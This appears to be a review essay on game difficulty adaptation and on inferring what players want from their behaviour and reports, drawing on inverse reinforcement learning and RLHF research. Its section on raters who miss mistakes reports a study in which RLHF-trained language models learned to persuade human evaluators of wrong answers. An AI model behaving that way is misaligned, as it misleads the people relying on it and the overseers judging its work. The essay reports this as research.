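The experiments that failed to find a peak were short. Klimmt and colleagues' students played for ten minutes, and the children in Lomas and colleagues' first experiment answered questions for only about a minute. Klimmt and colleagues argue that people starting an unfamiliar game depend on visible success to judge how they are doing. After eight more hours, they would know what counts as a good performance and might find easy kills boring. This is plausible, and ten-minute experiments can't refute it. But it supports making the game harder as players become familiar with it, not keeping their success rate constant. Holding everyone at 50% would do little good for either beginners or experts. Klimmt and colleagues recommend raising the difficulty faster than players improve, so that experts fail more often than beginners.

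Another possible reply is that the experimenters didn't change the difficulty enough. This seems unlikely for Cutting and colleagues' game, in which everybody won on one setting and 94% lost on another. In *Objective difficulty-skill balance impacts perceived balance but not behaviour*, Deterding and Cutting (2023) ran a second preregistered study with 309 people and a similar game. Changing the difficulty affected how balanced players thought the game was, so they had evidently noticed the change, but it did not affect their behaviour.

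Cutting and colleagues raise a better objection to their own result. Their opponent adapted so well that players' margins barely changed between the first game and the last. If people enjoy getting better at something, the experiment removed what they would have enjoyed. Brändle and colleagues make the same point in favour of their learning account. If the objection is right, challenge could still matter to players, but difficulty adjustment would have a problem, because a system that cancels out every improvement may leave players with no sign that they have improved.

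Educational games may also be a special case. Children mostly played Battleship Numberline during school hours, when the alternative might have been a worksheet. Lomas and colleagues suggest that three features of the game may explain why their results differ from the chess study. The game had no winning or losing, so there could be no close finishes. Players didn't know in advance how hard their version would be. Hitting a small submarine also brought no extra status, whereas beating a strong chess opponent improves a player's ranking. These features don't explain why Klimmt and colleagues' shooter players liked the easy setting too.

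Finally, players differ in why they play. Suppose half of them rate an easy game 6 and a hard one 4, while the other half do the reverse. Both games average 5, so comparing the averages would show no difference, even though every player has a strong preference. Robb and Zhang describe a study of 90 people by Alexander and colleagues that found such a split. Casual players preferred a game that adapted to their performance, while experienced players preferred one that got steadily harder. The result is tentative because only 19 of the 90 were casual players and participants classified themselves. If it is right, it supports adapting to the player but not matching difficulty to skill, because the two groups differed in how they liked the difficulty to change.

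### Letting players choose

If people differ this much, the simplest remedy is to let them set the difficulty. The first experiment in *Is Difficulty Overrated?* covered 10,472 sessions of an online educational game. The researchers gave some players a random difficulty and let others choose. The easiest levels were the most motivating for players who had no choice, while moderately difficult levels were the most motivating for those who chose.

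When players choose their own difficulty, those who choose a moderate level may differ from those who choose an easy one, and this alone could reverse the result that random assignment would give. Choosing a challenge could also make it more enjoyable, since knowing the difficulty in advance could make a success feel more valuable, and a player who has chosen a hard level has less reason to resent it. But the reversal can happen without any such effect. Suppose that everyone would play longer on the easy level, with confident players making 24 attempts there and 20 on the moderate level, and hesitant players making 12 and 8. With equal numbers of each and random assignment, the easy level averages 18 attempts and the moderate level 14. If the players choose instead, and the confident ones all pick moderate while the hesitant ones all pick easy, the moderate level averages 20 attempts and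 the easy level 12, although choosing has not changed how long anybody would play at either level.

A cleaner test would let one group choose their difficulty, then give each player in a second group the difficulty that someone in the first had chosen. Both groups would play the same mix of difficulties, so any overall difference between them would come from having the choice.

Robb and Zhang describe a study by Nagle and colleagues of a memory-training game in which players had to remember the locations of a list of objects. People enjoyed the game more when they controlled the difficulty but performed better when the system adjusted it automatically. Sharek and Wiebe likewise found that players of a puzzle game reached harder levels sooner with automatic adjustment than when they chose between an easier and a harder level each time. In a training game, the version players enjoy more may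 therefore be less useful.

How a game presents the choice also matters, which Smeddinck and colleagues studied in *How to Present Game Difficulty Choices?* (2016). With the usual menu of easy, normal and hard, players have to decide before they know the game. Jenova Chen's game flOw builds the decision into play. The player steers a small creature through water. Eating one kind of organism takes it down to a deeper level with more dangerous creatures, and eating another takes it back up. Players can move up when they feel overwhelmed or down when they are bored, without opening a menu or admitting that the game is too hard, and the game doesn't need to estimate their skill.

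A log of these choices would be better evidence of taste than wins and losses, but still imperfect. A player may dive in flOw to see what is down there, whatever the difficulty. Pride can also influence the choice. Cutting and colleagues note that some communities of players, particularly male ones, treat hard games as the only real ones, so picking "hard" may be a way of belonging. Suppose a player would get one unit less enjoyment from the hard setting than from the normal one, but two units of pride from choosing it. The net advantage of "hard" is one unit, and the logistic choice rule with β = 1 predicts that the player will choose it 73% of the time. An analyst who leaves pride out of the model will infer that the player enjoys hard games more.

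Players also have to predict what they will enjoy, often from a single word on a menu. In Super Mario Maker, level creators sorted their levels into four difficulty categories, and Brändle and colleagues found that these labels did not always match how many players finished the levels. Players liked levels best when the labels did match. If someone picks a level marked "easy", fails repeatedly and gives up, this suggests that the label may be inaccurate, but it is weak evidence about whether they like easy games.

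### Aiming at the wrong target

Cutting and colleagues' opponent shows that controlling difficulty accurately can achieve little without the right target. The median result in each group was within three points of the intended margin, on a scale from −81 to 81. Few commercial games can control their difficulty so precisely. Yet players did not detectably prefer one target margin to another.

A simple model shows why a better estimate of skill can't solve this. Suppose a player's chance of success depends on skill minus difficulty:

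P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−(skill − difficulty)))

A system that aims for a 50% win rate sets the difficulty equal to the player's skill, and one that aims for 90% sets it 2.2 units lower. Telemetry can make the estimate of skill exact, but wins and losses contain no information about which win rate to aim for.

A more accurate estimate of a player's skill can even make the game worse for them. For example, a player might most enjoy succeeding 90% of the time, in a game whose designer assumed that everybody prefers 50%. If the system underestimates this player's skill by 2.2 units, it will set the difficulty the player likes best. As it collects more data and corrects the error, the player will fail more often, until they fail half the time.

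## Can what a player wants be separated from what a player can do?

Choices seem to reveal more about taste than wins and losses do, because a player who keeps jumping for a coin presumably wants it. But players also consider their chances of success when they choose, so their choices reflect both what they want and what they can do.

Suppose a coin sits on a high ledge, and trying for it costs 0.2 units of time and effort. If the player has a chance p of reaching the coin and gets v units of value from it, the logistic choice rule with β = 5 gives:

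P(try) = 1/(1 + exp(−5(pv − 0.2)))

Player A loves coins but jumps badly (v = 1, p = 0.3). Player B jumps well but doesn't care much about coins (v = 1/3, p = 0.9). Both have pv = 0.3, so both try 62% of the time. Every other combination with the same product, such as p = 0.5 and v = 0.6, predicts the same behaviour. Attempts alone therefore can't identify the value of the coin, even with unlimited data.

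The difference appears when the designer lowers the ledge until everybody can reach the coin (p = 1). A then tries 98% of the time and B only 66%. The low ledge is also a good test of taste. B walks past the coin 34% of the time and A less than 2%, so a single refusal favours B's tastes over A's by about 19 to 1.

An analyst who can't change the level might look at how often each player succeeds. A reaches the coin on 30% of attempts and B on 90%, and dividing 0.3 by these rates gives the correct values of 1 and 1/3. But players choose based on the p they believe they have, which may differ from their real success rate. Suppose player C cares as little about coins as B and expects to jump as well, but actually jumps as badly as A. At least until the failures change C's mind, C tries 62% of the time and succeeds on 30% of attempts, exactly like A. The analyst would conclude that C loves coins,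 but C would try only 66% of the time on the low ledge.

### What unlimited data leaves open

Ng and Russell (2000), in one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning, described the general problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Even a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every choice is then equally good. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), the early methods picked the reward under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. A different rule might pick a different reward from the same data.

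In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much each kind of data leaves undetermined about a person's preferences. They assumed that the researcher has unlimited data and knows exactly how people choose.

| Data | What the data cannot settle |
|---|---|
| Perfect behaviour | Any change to the rewards that leaves the same actions best |
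| Behaviour that follows a logistic rule | Rewards that cancel out along the way, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | The scale of the rewards and, in some environments, everything except their order and which of them are zero |
| Comparisons of clips that follow a logistic rule | Only the rewards for events that can't happen |

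Noisy choices contain more information than perfect ones because how often a player chooses something shows how strongly they prefer it. A player who never made mistakes would try for every coin worth more than the effort, so the analyst would learn only that pv is above 0.2. Noise helps only if researchers know its exact form and see each choice many times, which is rare.

Rewards that cancel out are often harmless. Suppose a player gains two units of reward on entering a cave and loses two on leaving it. If the level always ends outside and later rewards aren't discounted, the player will behave just like someone who doesn't care about caves.

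It is harder to tell which outcomes a player finds rewarding. Player D jumps as badly as A and knows it, but gets no reward from the coin. D enjoys falling into the water below, which happens on 70% of attempts and is worth 0.43 each time. The average value of a jump is again 0.3, so D, like A, tries 62% of the time. Both succeed on 30% of attempts. A and D therefore look the same even if the analyst and the player both know the player's skill exactly. On the low ledge D would try only 27% of the time, because D would no longer get the fun of falling.

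Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If rewards can depend on an action's outcome, a learned reward can fit the original environment perfectly and still take any value where a new environment works differently. They also point out that this ambiguity often does no harm when a system will act in the environment where it learned. If a game never changes the ledge, the reason people jump doesn't matter. Adaptive games face the harder case because they are designed to change the environment. But they can also collect data from several versions of a level, which Skalse and colleagues recommend to reduce the ambiguity.

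### Taste or irrationality?

Lowering the ledge separates A from B only if players tend to choose what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could learn without assuming this. They describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's skill and biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

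Scientists usually deal with such freedom by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and found that preferring simpler descriptions doesn't help. In one of the shortest descriptions of a person, they want nothing and just happen to behave as they do. In another, about as short, they want to do exactly what they do at each moment and always succeed. A believable description would be much longer, because it would have to include how much each bias affects each kind of decision.

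Preferring simpler explanations doesn't even rule out the opposite reward. In the coin example, a player could dislike coins (v = −1), enjoy the effort of jumping (a cost of −0.2) and tend to choose what they like least (β = −5). The minus signs cancel, so this player tries 62% of the time on the high ledge and 98% on the low one, exactly like A. They would match A at any other height too, so further changes to the level would not tell the two apart. We would reject this account because of what we already believe about people, not because of the telemetry.

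Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a gap in their argument. They prove that the silly descriptions are short, given a reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that every sensible description is much longer, and support this with examples of how complicated human biases are. Their result also doesn't imply that inferring preferences is hopeless. People often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and which behaviour is roughly sensible. An analyst has to build assumptions like these into the model. Even the weak assumption that players usually try to get what they like excludes the player who chooses what they like least.

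### How much does a wrong model matter?

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters how much small errors in the model distort the preferences inferred from it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first shows that the distortion can be large. When people choose from a continuous range, such as how hard to push a joystick, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, and the analyst could still get their reward badly wrong. Hong and colleagues constructed this case by changing the probabilities of precisely the actions that appeared in the analyst's data. Real biases are unlikely to line up with a dataset in this way.

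Their second result is more encouraging:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

Here the model's error is the gap between its predicted choice probabilities and the person's real ones, measured by KL divergence, and c is larger when choices respond more sharply to the reward. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the right. The result requires that once a rising reward has made an action less likely, raising that reward further never makes the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition, but most of the biases they simulated met it.

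Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The players didn't allow properly for gravity, and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways to reach the pad. An analyst who assumed competent play might conclude that they were aiming for a spot closer to where they crashed. Hong and colleagues knew where the pad was, so they could measure this error. As they moved their model from near-perfect play towards how these people actually played, its estimate of the pad's position steadily improved.

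This is only limited reassurance for an analyst with ordinary telemetry. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify the reward if the model were right, which sets aside the problem of players A and B. Their limit also depends on the model's error at the true reward, which the analyst doesn't know. Suppose the analyst wrongly believes that A jumps as well as B. With the true value of v = 1, the model would predict that A tries 97% of the time, when A actually tries 62% of the time. But the analyst will choose v to fit the data, and v = 1/3 gives the correct rate. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that the model has the player's skill right.

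Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, argue that correctly modelled biases can even help an analyst infer what people want. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and tried to infer their rewards. In one set of environments, every type of bias except a distorted view of gains and losses could make people's behaviour more informative about their rewards than perfectly rational behaviour, given enough data.

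Their driving example shows why. A simulated driver merges into traffic and may care a little or a lot about speed. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead merge in much the same way whatever their preference, but those who plan only three steps ahead leave the road to overtake if they care a lot about speed. Given four possible rewards, the analyst typically gave the true one a probability of about 50% for the short-sighted drivers and about 25%, no better than guessing, for the others.

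The same study found that wrongly treating a biased person as noisy could be worse than ignoring their behaviour. Models with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did better than this standard assumption of noise. These results came from simulations, because Chan and colleagues had no independent way to know a real person's reward. They answer the pessimists only partly, because biases are useful to an analyst who knows which ones a player has, but learning that from behaviour raises the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

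### Players whose tastes are known

Simulated players also offer a way to test a player model, because the researcher sets their tastes and can check whether the model recovers them. Lu and colleagues did this in August 2026 with bots that play a shooting game in which enemies fill the screen with bullets. Each bot has four traits on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Dodging mainly sets how often the bot reconsiders its movements, from every 420 milliseconds to every 80.
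- Collecting sets the share of time that the bot is willing to chase rewards.
- Aggression does the same for chasing enemies, and also makes the bot fly closer to them.
- Skill, despite its name, is the probability that the bot uses a special ability when it has a good opportunity.

A number in a bot's code may not affect its behaviour as the programmer intended, so Lu and colleagues required each trait to pass a test. They ran the bot at six settings of the trait, five times each, and measured a behaviour they had not used to define the trait. For collecting, this was the share of available rewards that the bot picked up. The behaviour had to rise or fall steadily with the trait, with a rank correlation of at least 0.6. Changing one trait also could not systematically shift the behaviours linked to the other three, and differences between settings had to exceed the variation between repeated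 runs. They fixed these rules before they saw any model's answers, and all four traits passed.

They then turned each session into a text record that included the options the bot had declined. Each record noted when the bot left a reward that was within reach, which distinguishes choosing not to take a reward from being unable to. A large language model read each record three times and estimated the four traits. They also gave it about a hundred examples of behaviour paired with known traits, and full records of the two most similar sessions.

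The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and true traits in 90 test sessions, where 1 means the two orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The regression is a conventional statistical model that the researchers trained on 210 labelled sessions.

| Trait | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.5 | Simple rule | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
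| Collecting | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Aggression | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Skill (using abilities) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

A bot's preference for collecting was hard to infer even with the regression, and Lu and colleagues traced this to the game. In the standard level, defeated enemies dropped the rewards, so bots that seldom fought had little to collect and behaved much the same whether or not they wanted rewards. When the researchers built a level that supplied rewards directly, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for collecting rose from 0.43 to 0.92, and every other method they tried there scored at least 0.84. Even the simple rule scored 0.91, which indicates that the improvement came from giving the bots rewards they could choose to collect or ignore.

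Recording declined options helped less consistently. In a separate comparison of 300 sessions, removing the declined options lowered the skill score from 0.74 to 0.59 and the collecting score only from 0.39 to 0.35, while the aggression score rose from 0.50 to 0.55. Recording declined rewards can't help much in a level that offers few rewards.

These bots are easier to understand than people in one respect, because Lu and colleagues gave each trait its own part of the program. A bot's decision to collect doesn't depend on how good it is at dodging, although it does check that the route is safe. Players A and B are confusing because people multiply how much they want something by their chance of getting it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can separate a lack of interest from a lack of opportunity, but it provides much less evidence that a model could separate a lack of interest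 from a lack of ability.

The researchers next used the estimated traits to adjust levels for five bots, ranging from novice to expert. Four of the five survived with levels based on their estimated traits, the same number as with their true traits. None survived with levels based on another profile, two survived at a uniform difficulty, and three survived when the game simply became easier. Each bot played each version only once, so the gap between four survivors and three could easily be luck, but the failure of all five bots with the wrong profile is more convincing.

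Finally, 12 people played a standard level and answered a questionnaire about how they play. Each then played one level based on their behaviour and one based on their answers, without knowing which was which. Lu and colleagues report higher scores for the levels based on behaviour, but they did not measure enjoyment. They averaged new ratings of the four traits from the same language model that had first rated the players' traits from their behaviour. If the ratings measure stable traits, they should hardly change from one level to the next, so higher ratings don't show that the behavioural profile was more accurate. The levels based on behaviour may have given players more chances to collect things and use their abilities.

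An older project suggests that success with bots may not carry over to people. In *Uma metodologia para modelagem de jogadores baseada em aprendizado de máquina*, Machado (2013) trained classifiers on computer-controlled players of the strategy game Civilization IV, whose preferences, such as for culture or military power, are written in the game's code. Machado then applied the classifiers to seven people, who said afterwards what they had preferred. The best classifier for each preference was right between 61% and 95% of the time, but for five of the six preferences, none of the three classifiers beat a rule that always gave the more common answer. It isn't clear how much of this poor performance was due to the classifiers, because people may also have misreported their preferences.

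### Inverse reinforcement learning on real players

In *Beyond Winning and Losing*, Wang, Sun and Zheng (2018) applied IRL to three years of records from more than 70,000 players of the online role-playing game World of Warcraft. The records gave each player's location every ten minutes. They took five motives from earlier surveys of players and defined each by something countable. For each motive, a neural network estimated how good every possible move would be for a player who cared only about that motive. They then looked for the mixture of motives under which the players' actual moves came closest to being the best available.

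| Motive | What the researchers counted | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Speed of gaining levels, compared with the average | 0.40 |
| Relationship | Time in the current guild (a lasting group of players) | 0.21 |
| Teamwork | Recent visits to areas that involve teamwork | 0.16 |
| Escapism | Length of the recent session and number of days played in a row | 0.12 |
| Competition | Visits to areas for fighting other players | 0.10 |

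Wang and colleagues tested whether the mixture of motives predicted where players went next. It was right 56.5% of the time, although players often had dozens of areas to choose from. A model of players who cared only about advancement was right 45.9% of the time, and a classifier that imitated players without estimating their motives was right 31.0% of the time. Small random changes to the weights lowered the mixture's accuracy to 52.5%, so the particular weights mattered. This is good evidence that several motives describe these players better than one.

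It is unclear whether the weights measure what players wanted, because nobody asked the players. Wang and colleagues note that the differences between groups agree with earlier studies of the game. For instance, guild members had a higher weight on relationships. But the researchers had defined that motive as time spent in a guild, so this agreement was almost guaranteed.

They also found that the weight on advancement rose sharply around November 2008, when an expansion raised the maximum level from 70 to 80. Before then, players at level 70 had no more levels to gain. Wang and colleagues explain the rise partly by these players rushing to the new maximum. The players may have wanted to advance all along, and the weight may have risen because they now could. Similarly, a poor estimate of collecting could come from a level with nothing to collect.

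The method also assumes that everyone plays as well as possible for their own mixture of motives, allowing for some mistakes. Wang and colleagues admit that they therefore cannot explain people who spend hundreds of hours on solo quests without gaining many levels. These players might love the quests, or they might not know a faster way to advance. A designer who wanted to help would need to know which, because advice on levelling would help the second group but irritate the first.

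Missing knowledge causes the same problem in interactive stories. *Exploring Apprenticeship Learning for Player Modelling in Interactive Narratives* (Rivera-Villicana, Zambetta and colleagues, 2019) applied IRL to 36 playthroughs, by 23 people, of a shortened version of the text adventure Anchorhead. Players discover the world as they go, so someone may ignore a key because they haven't yet found the door. Of the three values of β tested, the lowest, 0.1, gave the best match. At that value, the model predicts that a player choosing between two options will pick the better one only 52% of the time if it is better by one unit. The model therefore treated much of what people did as random, although some of it may have been sensible given what they knew.

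An experiment with a simpler game shows how an inferred reward can reflect what a player can do. In *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rucker, Watson and colleagues, 2020), players had 15 seconds to touch as many targets as they could with the cursor. The researchers inferred a reward from the recorded movements of two selected players when every target was worth one point. They explain that if a player always went for nearby targets first, the method would give nearby targets a high reward. But such a player may choose nearby targets only because they are quicker to reach.

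The inferred rewards were still useful. When Rucker and colleagues used them to set the points for new players, some groups touched significantly more targets than a control group. The researchers regard these rewards as information about behaviour and doubt that observation alone can reveal what someone finds rewarding. This uncertainty hardly matters for teaching a skill, because a reward that mixes preference with ability can still encourage people to copy an expert's technique.

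### Raters who miss mistakes

The coin problem also arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The people who compare a language model's answers may want correct answers but be unable to tell which ones are correct. They can reward only the qualities they notice, so the reward model treats the limits of their ability as part of their preferences.

Suppose a rater values correctness at 3 units and polished writing at 1, and compares a plain correct answer with a polished wrong one. If the rater spots the error, the correct answer seems 2 units better, and the rater chooses it 88% of the time. If the rater misses the error, the polished answer seems 1 unit better, and the rater chooses the correct one only 27% of the time. A rater who spots one error in five will therefore choose the correct answer in 39% of comparisons. The reward model will then score the polished wrong answer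 0.44 units higher, although the rater values correctness three times as much as polish.

A rater who spotted every error but valued correctness at only 0.56 units would make the same choices at the same rate. These two raters are like players A and B, and more comparisons of the same kind can't tell them apart. Extra raters would average out careless mistakes but not a weakness they all share. In this example, raters would have to catch about 38% of the errors before they chose the correct answer half the time.

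Training a language model on such a reward also changes the answers that raters see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that training made models more convincing to human raters without making them more correct. They argue that the reward led the models to exploit the raters' weaknesses and persuade them even when the answers were wrong.

To test this explanation, Wen and colleagues replaced the reward with one that didn't depend on human judgement. The model earned a reward only if it answered a question correctly or, in a programming task, wrote a program that passed every test. The models' outputs were correct more often, but the evaluators' approval rose only slightly or even fell. So approval and correctness could each rise with little or no gain in the other.

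The low approval in the second experiment wasn't entirely the evaluators' fault. The reward for question answering didn't depend on the explanations, which were generally unconvincing, so evaluators often said they were unsure. That is a reasonable response to a correct answer with a poor explanation, and people may rightly want explanations they can follow. But it means that a reward model trained on approval would combine whether the answer is right, whether the explanation is good, and whether the evaluator can tell. Wen and colleagues could separate correctness from the rest because they had answer keys and program tests, but developers often turn to human judgements because they have neither.

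## What do players' own reports add, and what do they distort?

Game researchers also have no independent way to check whether a level is fun, so many of them ask the players. In Yannakakis and Togelius's experience-driven framework, researchers use the answers to help produce new levels. They collect reports on several levels, fit a model of player experience to them, and have a program search for the level with the best predicted report. The fullest example is a series of studies using a clone of Super Mario Bros, in which the player runs through a level, jumps over gaps and stomps on enemies.

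### Asking players about Mario levels

Pedersen, Togelius and Yannakakis (2009), in *Modeling Player Experience in Super Mario Bros*, described levels by the number of gaps, their average width, how evenly they were spread, and whether the player sometimes had to reverse direction. Each feature had a low and a high setting, which gave 16 kinds of level and 120 possible pairs. The analysis covered 120 people recruited online, who each played one pair twice, once in each order. After each pair, they said whether level A or level B was more fun, both were equally fun, or neither was fun. They answered similar questions about challenge and frustration.

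The game also logged how people played, for example how often they died and how long they stood still. Pedersen and colleagues used a single artificial neuron as their model. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. The level that the player preferred should get the higher score, but the answers don't say what either score should be, so the researchers couldn't train the neuron by comparing its output with a correct value. They evolved the weights instead. A program tried many sets of weights, kept those that best reproduced the players' answers, combined and altered them, and repeated the process. (RLHF developers solve the same problem with the Bradley–Terry rule.)

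| | Fun | Challenge | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences, out of 240 comparisons | 161 | 189 | 151 |
| Features in the best model | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Preferences predicted correctly | 69% | 78% | 89% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The accuracies are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same test results to choose which features to include.

Frustration was easy to predict because players usually found a level frustrating when they failed to finish it. A designer could learn most of this from telemetry alone. Reports add more where telemetry predicts them badly, as with fun. Kicking turtle shells, which bounce off walls and knock out enemies, was the action that correlated most strongly with fun. Pedersen and colleagues point out that none of the established theories of fun include setting off a complicated chain of events with a simple action.

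Players' reports also showed a link between challenge and fun that a designer relying on the log alone would have missed. Players tended to say they had more fun on the level they found more challenging, but none of the logged signs of challenge, such as wide gaps or deaths from falling, was associated with more fun.

However, the fun model relied mainly on what players did, which a designer can't directly control. None of the four level features correlated significantly with fun, and Pedersen and colleagues concluded that they couldn't reliably predict fun from the features they could change.

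### Building levels from the answers

Shaker, Yannakakis and Togelius (2010), in *Towards Automatic Personalized Content Generation for Platform Games*, tried to build levels anyway. They had 654 comparisons from 327 players, and they used larger neural networks, each of which had to use all four level features. The networks predicted 70% of preferences for fun, 75% for challenge and 89% for frustration. Similar networks had scored 74%, 79% and 91% on less than half as much data, so the earlier figures were probably a little too high.

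Later models were more accurate. Shaker, Yannakakis and Togelius, in *Towards Player-Driven Procedural Content Generation*, reported up to 75% for engagement (which had replaced fun in the questionnaire), 86% for frustration and 91% for challenge. *Fusing Visual and Behavioral Cues for Modeling User Experience in Games* (2013) added visual cues from 58 players to the gameplay data and reached 91% for engagement, 92% for frustration and 88% for challenge.

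Before fitting their models, Shaker and colleagues removed the comparisons in which players had answered "both" or "neither". These answers made up 30% of the data on fun. Someone who answers "neither" has reported that both levels were dull, but a model fitted only to clear preferences can learn only which of two levels is more fun, not whether either is fun.

To generate a level, the program combined the player's behaviour on the previous level with 12,000 settings of the four level features, then built the level with the highest predicted fun. This shortcut keeps the player's behaviour fixed while the level changes. For example, one input to the fun model was the time needed to finish the level, which wider gaps would surely change. In *The experience-driven perspective*, Shaker, Togelius and Yannakakis state the assumption that people mostly keep their playing style from one level to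 the next.

Shaker and colleagues tested the generator on two bots and then on people. Average predicted fun was 81% for a bot that moved at a leisurely pace and 69% for one that raced through, jumping and shooting almost constantly, though the researchers don't claim that the bots had fun. For four people who played 12 levels each, the averages ranged from 81% to 94%. The researchers had fitted the model to preferences between levels, so a higher percentage should mean a more enjoyable level, but it doesn't measure how enjoyable the level is in absolute terms.

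Predicted fun was high, but the only direct test gave almost no evidence that players enjoyed the adapted levels more. Ten people, including those four, compared a random level with the first level adapted to them, and six preferred the adapted one. If all ten had chosen at random, six or more would have picked the adapted level 38% of the time. The adapted level also came second, because the program needed data from some play before it could adapt, so practice might have made that level more enjoyable.

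### Comparisons or ratings?

The researchers could have asked players to rate each level from 1 to 5. One problem is that people use rating scales differently. Suppose a harsh rater would give level X a 3 and level Y a 2, while a generous rater would give X a 5 and Y a 4. Both prefer X. But if the harsh rater plays only X and the generous one plays only Y, Y gets the higher rating. Asking each person to compare the two levels avoids this.

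*Ratings are overrated!* (Yannakakis and Martínez, 2015) makes the general case for comparisons over ratings. It adds that the steps on a rating scale may not be equal, since the difference between "fairly" and "extremely" may be larger than the difference between "moderately" and "fairly". An analyst who averages the numbers 1 to 5 is assuming equal steps, which nobody has checked. Ratings can also drift during a session, as people rate the last things they try more highly.

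Evidence on order effects comes from a 2011 study by Yannakakis and Hallam, which compared ratings and rankings from the same participants in two datasets. The ratings were less consistent than the rankings and significantly favoured later items. But comparisons can have order effects too. Pedersen and colleagues found that players tended to call the second level of a pair more challenging, though they found no such effect for fun or frustration. Having everyone play each pair in both orders helps cancel out order effects. Where researchers have only ratings, Yannakakis and Martínez recommend converting them into rankings within each person and never comparing one person's ratings with another's.

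The main objection to comparisons is that they don't record how strongly players feel. Suppose a change to a game makes two levels slightly nicer and a third one miserable. The new version wins two comparisons out of three, although most players would be better off without it. Yannakakis and Martínez reply that ratings don't measure strength properly either, because nobody knows how far apart the points on a person's scale are. This is a good reason to distrust average ratings, but it doesn't help a designer who needs to know that the third level is miserable.

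*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) applies the objection to language models. In its example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error in response to one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units, while another gives slightly better responses to two other prompts, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two comparisons to one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only such comparisons can always find the best available model, because the same comparisons are consistent with different views about which improvements matter most, and the best model differs between those views.

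The Bradley–Terry rule infers strength of preference from how consistently people choose, and Skalse and colleagues' result for noisy comparisons relies on the same inference. But nearly everyone will reject a response with an obvious spelling mistake, about as consistently as they reject one with dangerous medical advice, even though the medical advice matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one judgement of each pair of responses, so developers can't see how consistent people would be.

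This matters in practice because training often improves some responses at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test comparisons while training a model on ordinary preferences. The model's overall fit improved, but it fitted 27% of the comparisons worse than at the start. The training method made these trade-offs between prompts without any information about which mattered more.

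Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked annotators how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected over 25,000 of these judgements, which took annotators roughly 6–10% longer than plain comparisons. One high value was for a question about data structures where the worse response was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, and one low value was for a choice between two adequate definitions of a nuclear family.

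A model trained on the payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain comparisons. Because it was trained on the same kind of data it had to predict, this mainly shows that the payments weren't just noise. More usefully, Whitfill and Slocum report that adding the payments to training improved results on other benchmarks, such as Arena-Hard.

However, payments bring back the problem of personal scales, because some people are freer with imaginary money than others. Whitfill and Slocum deal with this by dividing each annotator's payments by their standard deviation. This makes everyone's payments vary by the same amount, which is right only if everyone's feelings also vary by the same amount. Still, asking people to compare two things they have just seen, and then to say how much the difference matters, is a sensible compromise. Game researchers could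 ask players the same thing about two levels.

### Telling players that a game adapts

Neither kind of question helps if something other than the game changes what players report. *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games* (Denisova and Cairns, 2015) tested whether people would respond to an adaptation that didn't exist. Twenty-one people played two 20-minute sessions of Don't Starve, a survival game set in a randomly generated wilderness. The researchers told them that in one session the game would adapt the world to how well they played, but it adapted in neither.

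Players reported more immersion, or involvement in the game, in the supposedly adaptive session. They averaged 119.9 on a questionnaire scored from 31 to 155, compared with 111.9 in the other session. They also attributed random events to the AI. Some thought it had supplied resources when they needed them, and others thought it had sent more monsters after them. Eleven found the "adaptive" session more challenging and ten found it less so, but all believed afterwards that the game had adapted.

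These players knew that the researchers were interested in the difference between the sessions, so they may have looked for one or tried to give a helpful answer. In a second experiment, 40 new people played only one session each, and Denisova and Cairns told half of them that the game was adaptive. Again, the players who were told this reported more immersion, averaging 124.2 compared with 116.0. They were also more likely to agree that the game had matched the challenge to their skills, averaging 3.5 out of 5 compared with 2.5. A studio that surveyed only the players who were told the game was adaptive might have concluded that its difficulty adjustment was working. Enjoyment did not differ significantly between the groups.

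Denisova and Cairns (2019), in *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games*, then compared false adaptation with real adaptation. In their first experiment, 120 people played a zombie shooter with a 90-second timer. For half of them, the timer slowed down if they were doing badly and sped up if they were doing well. Regardless of which timer players had, the researchers told a third of them nothing about adaptation, told another third that the timer adapted, and explained to the rest how the adaptation worked.

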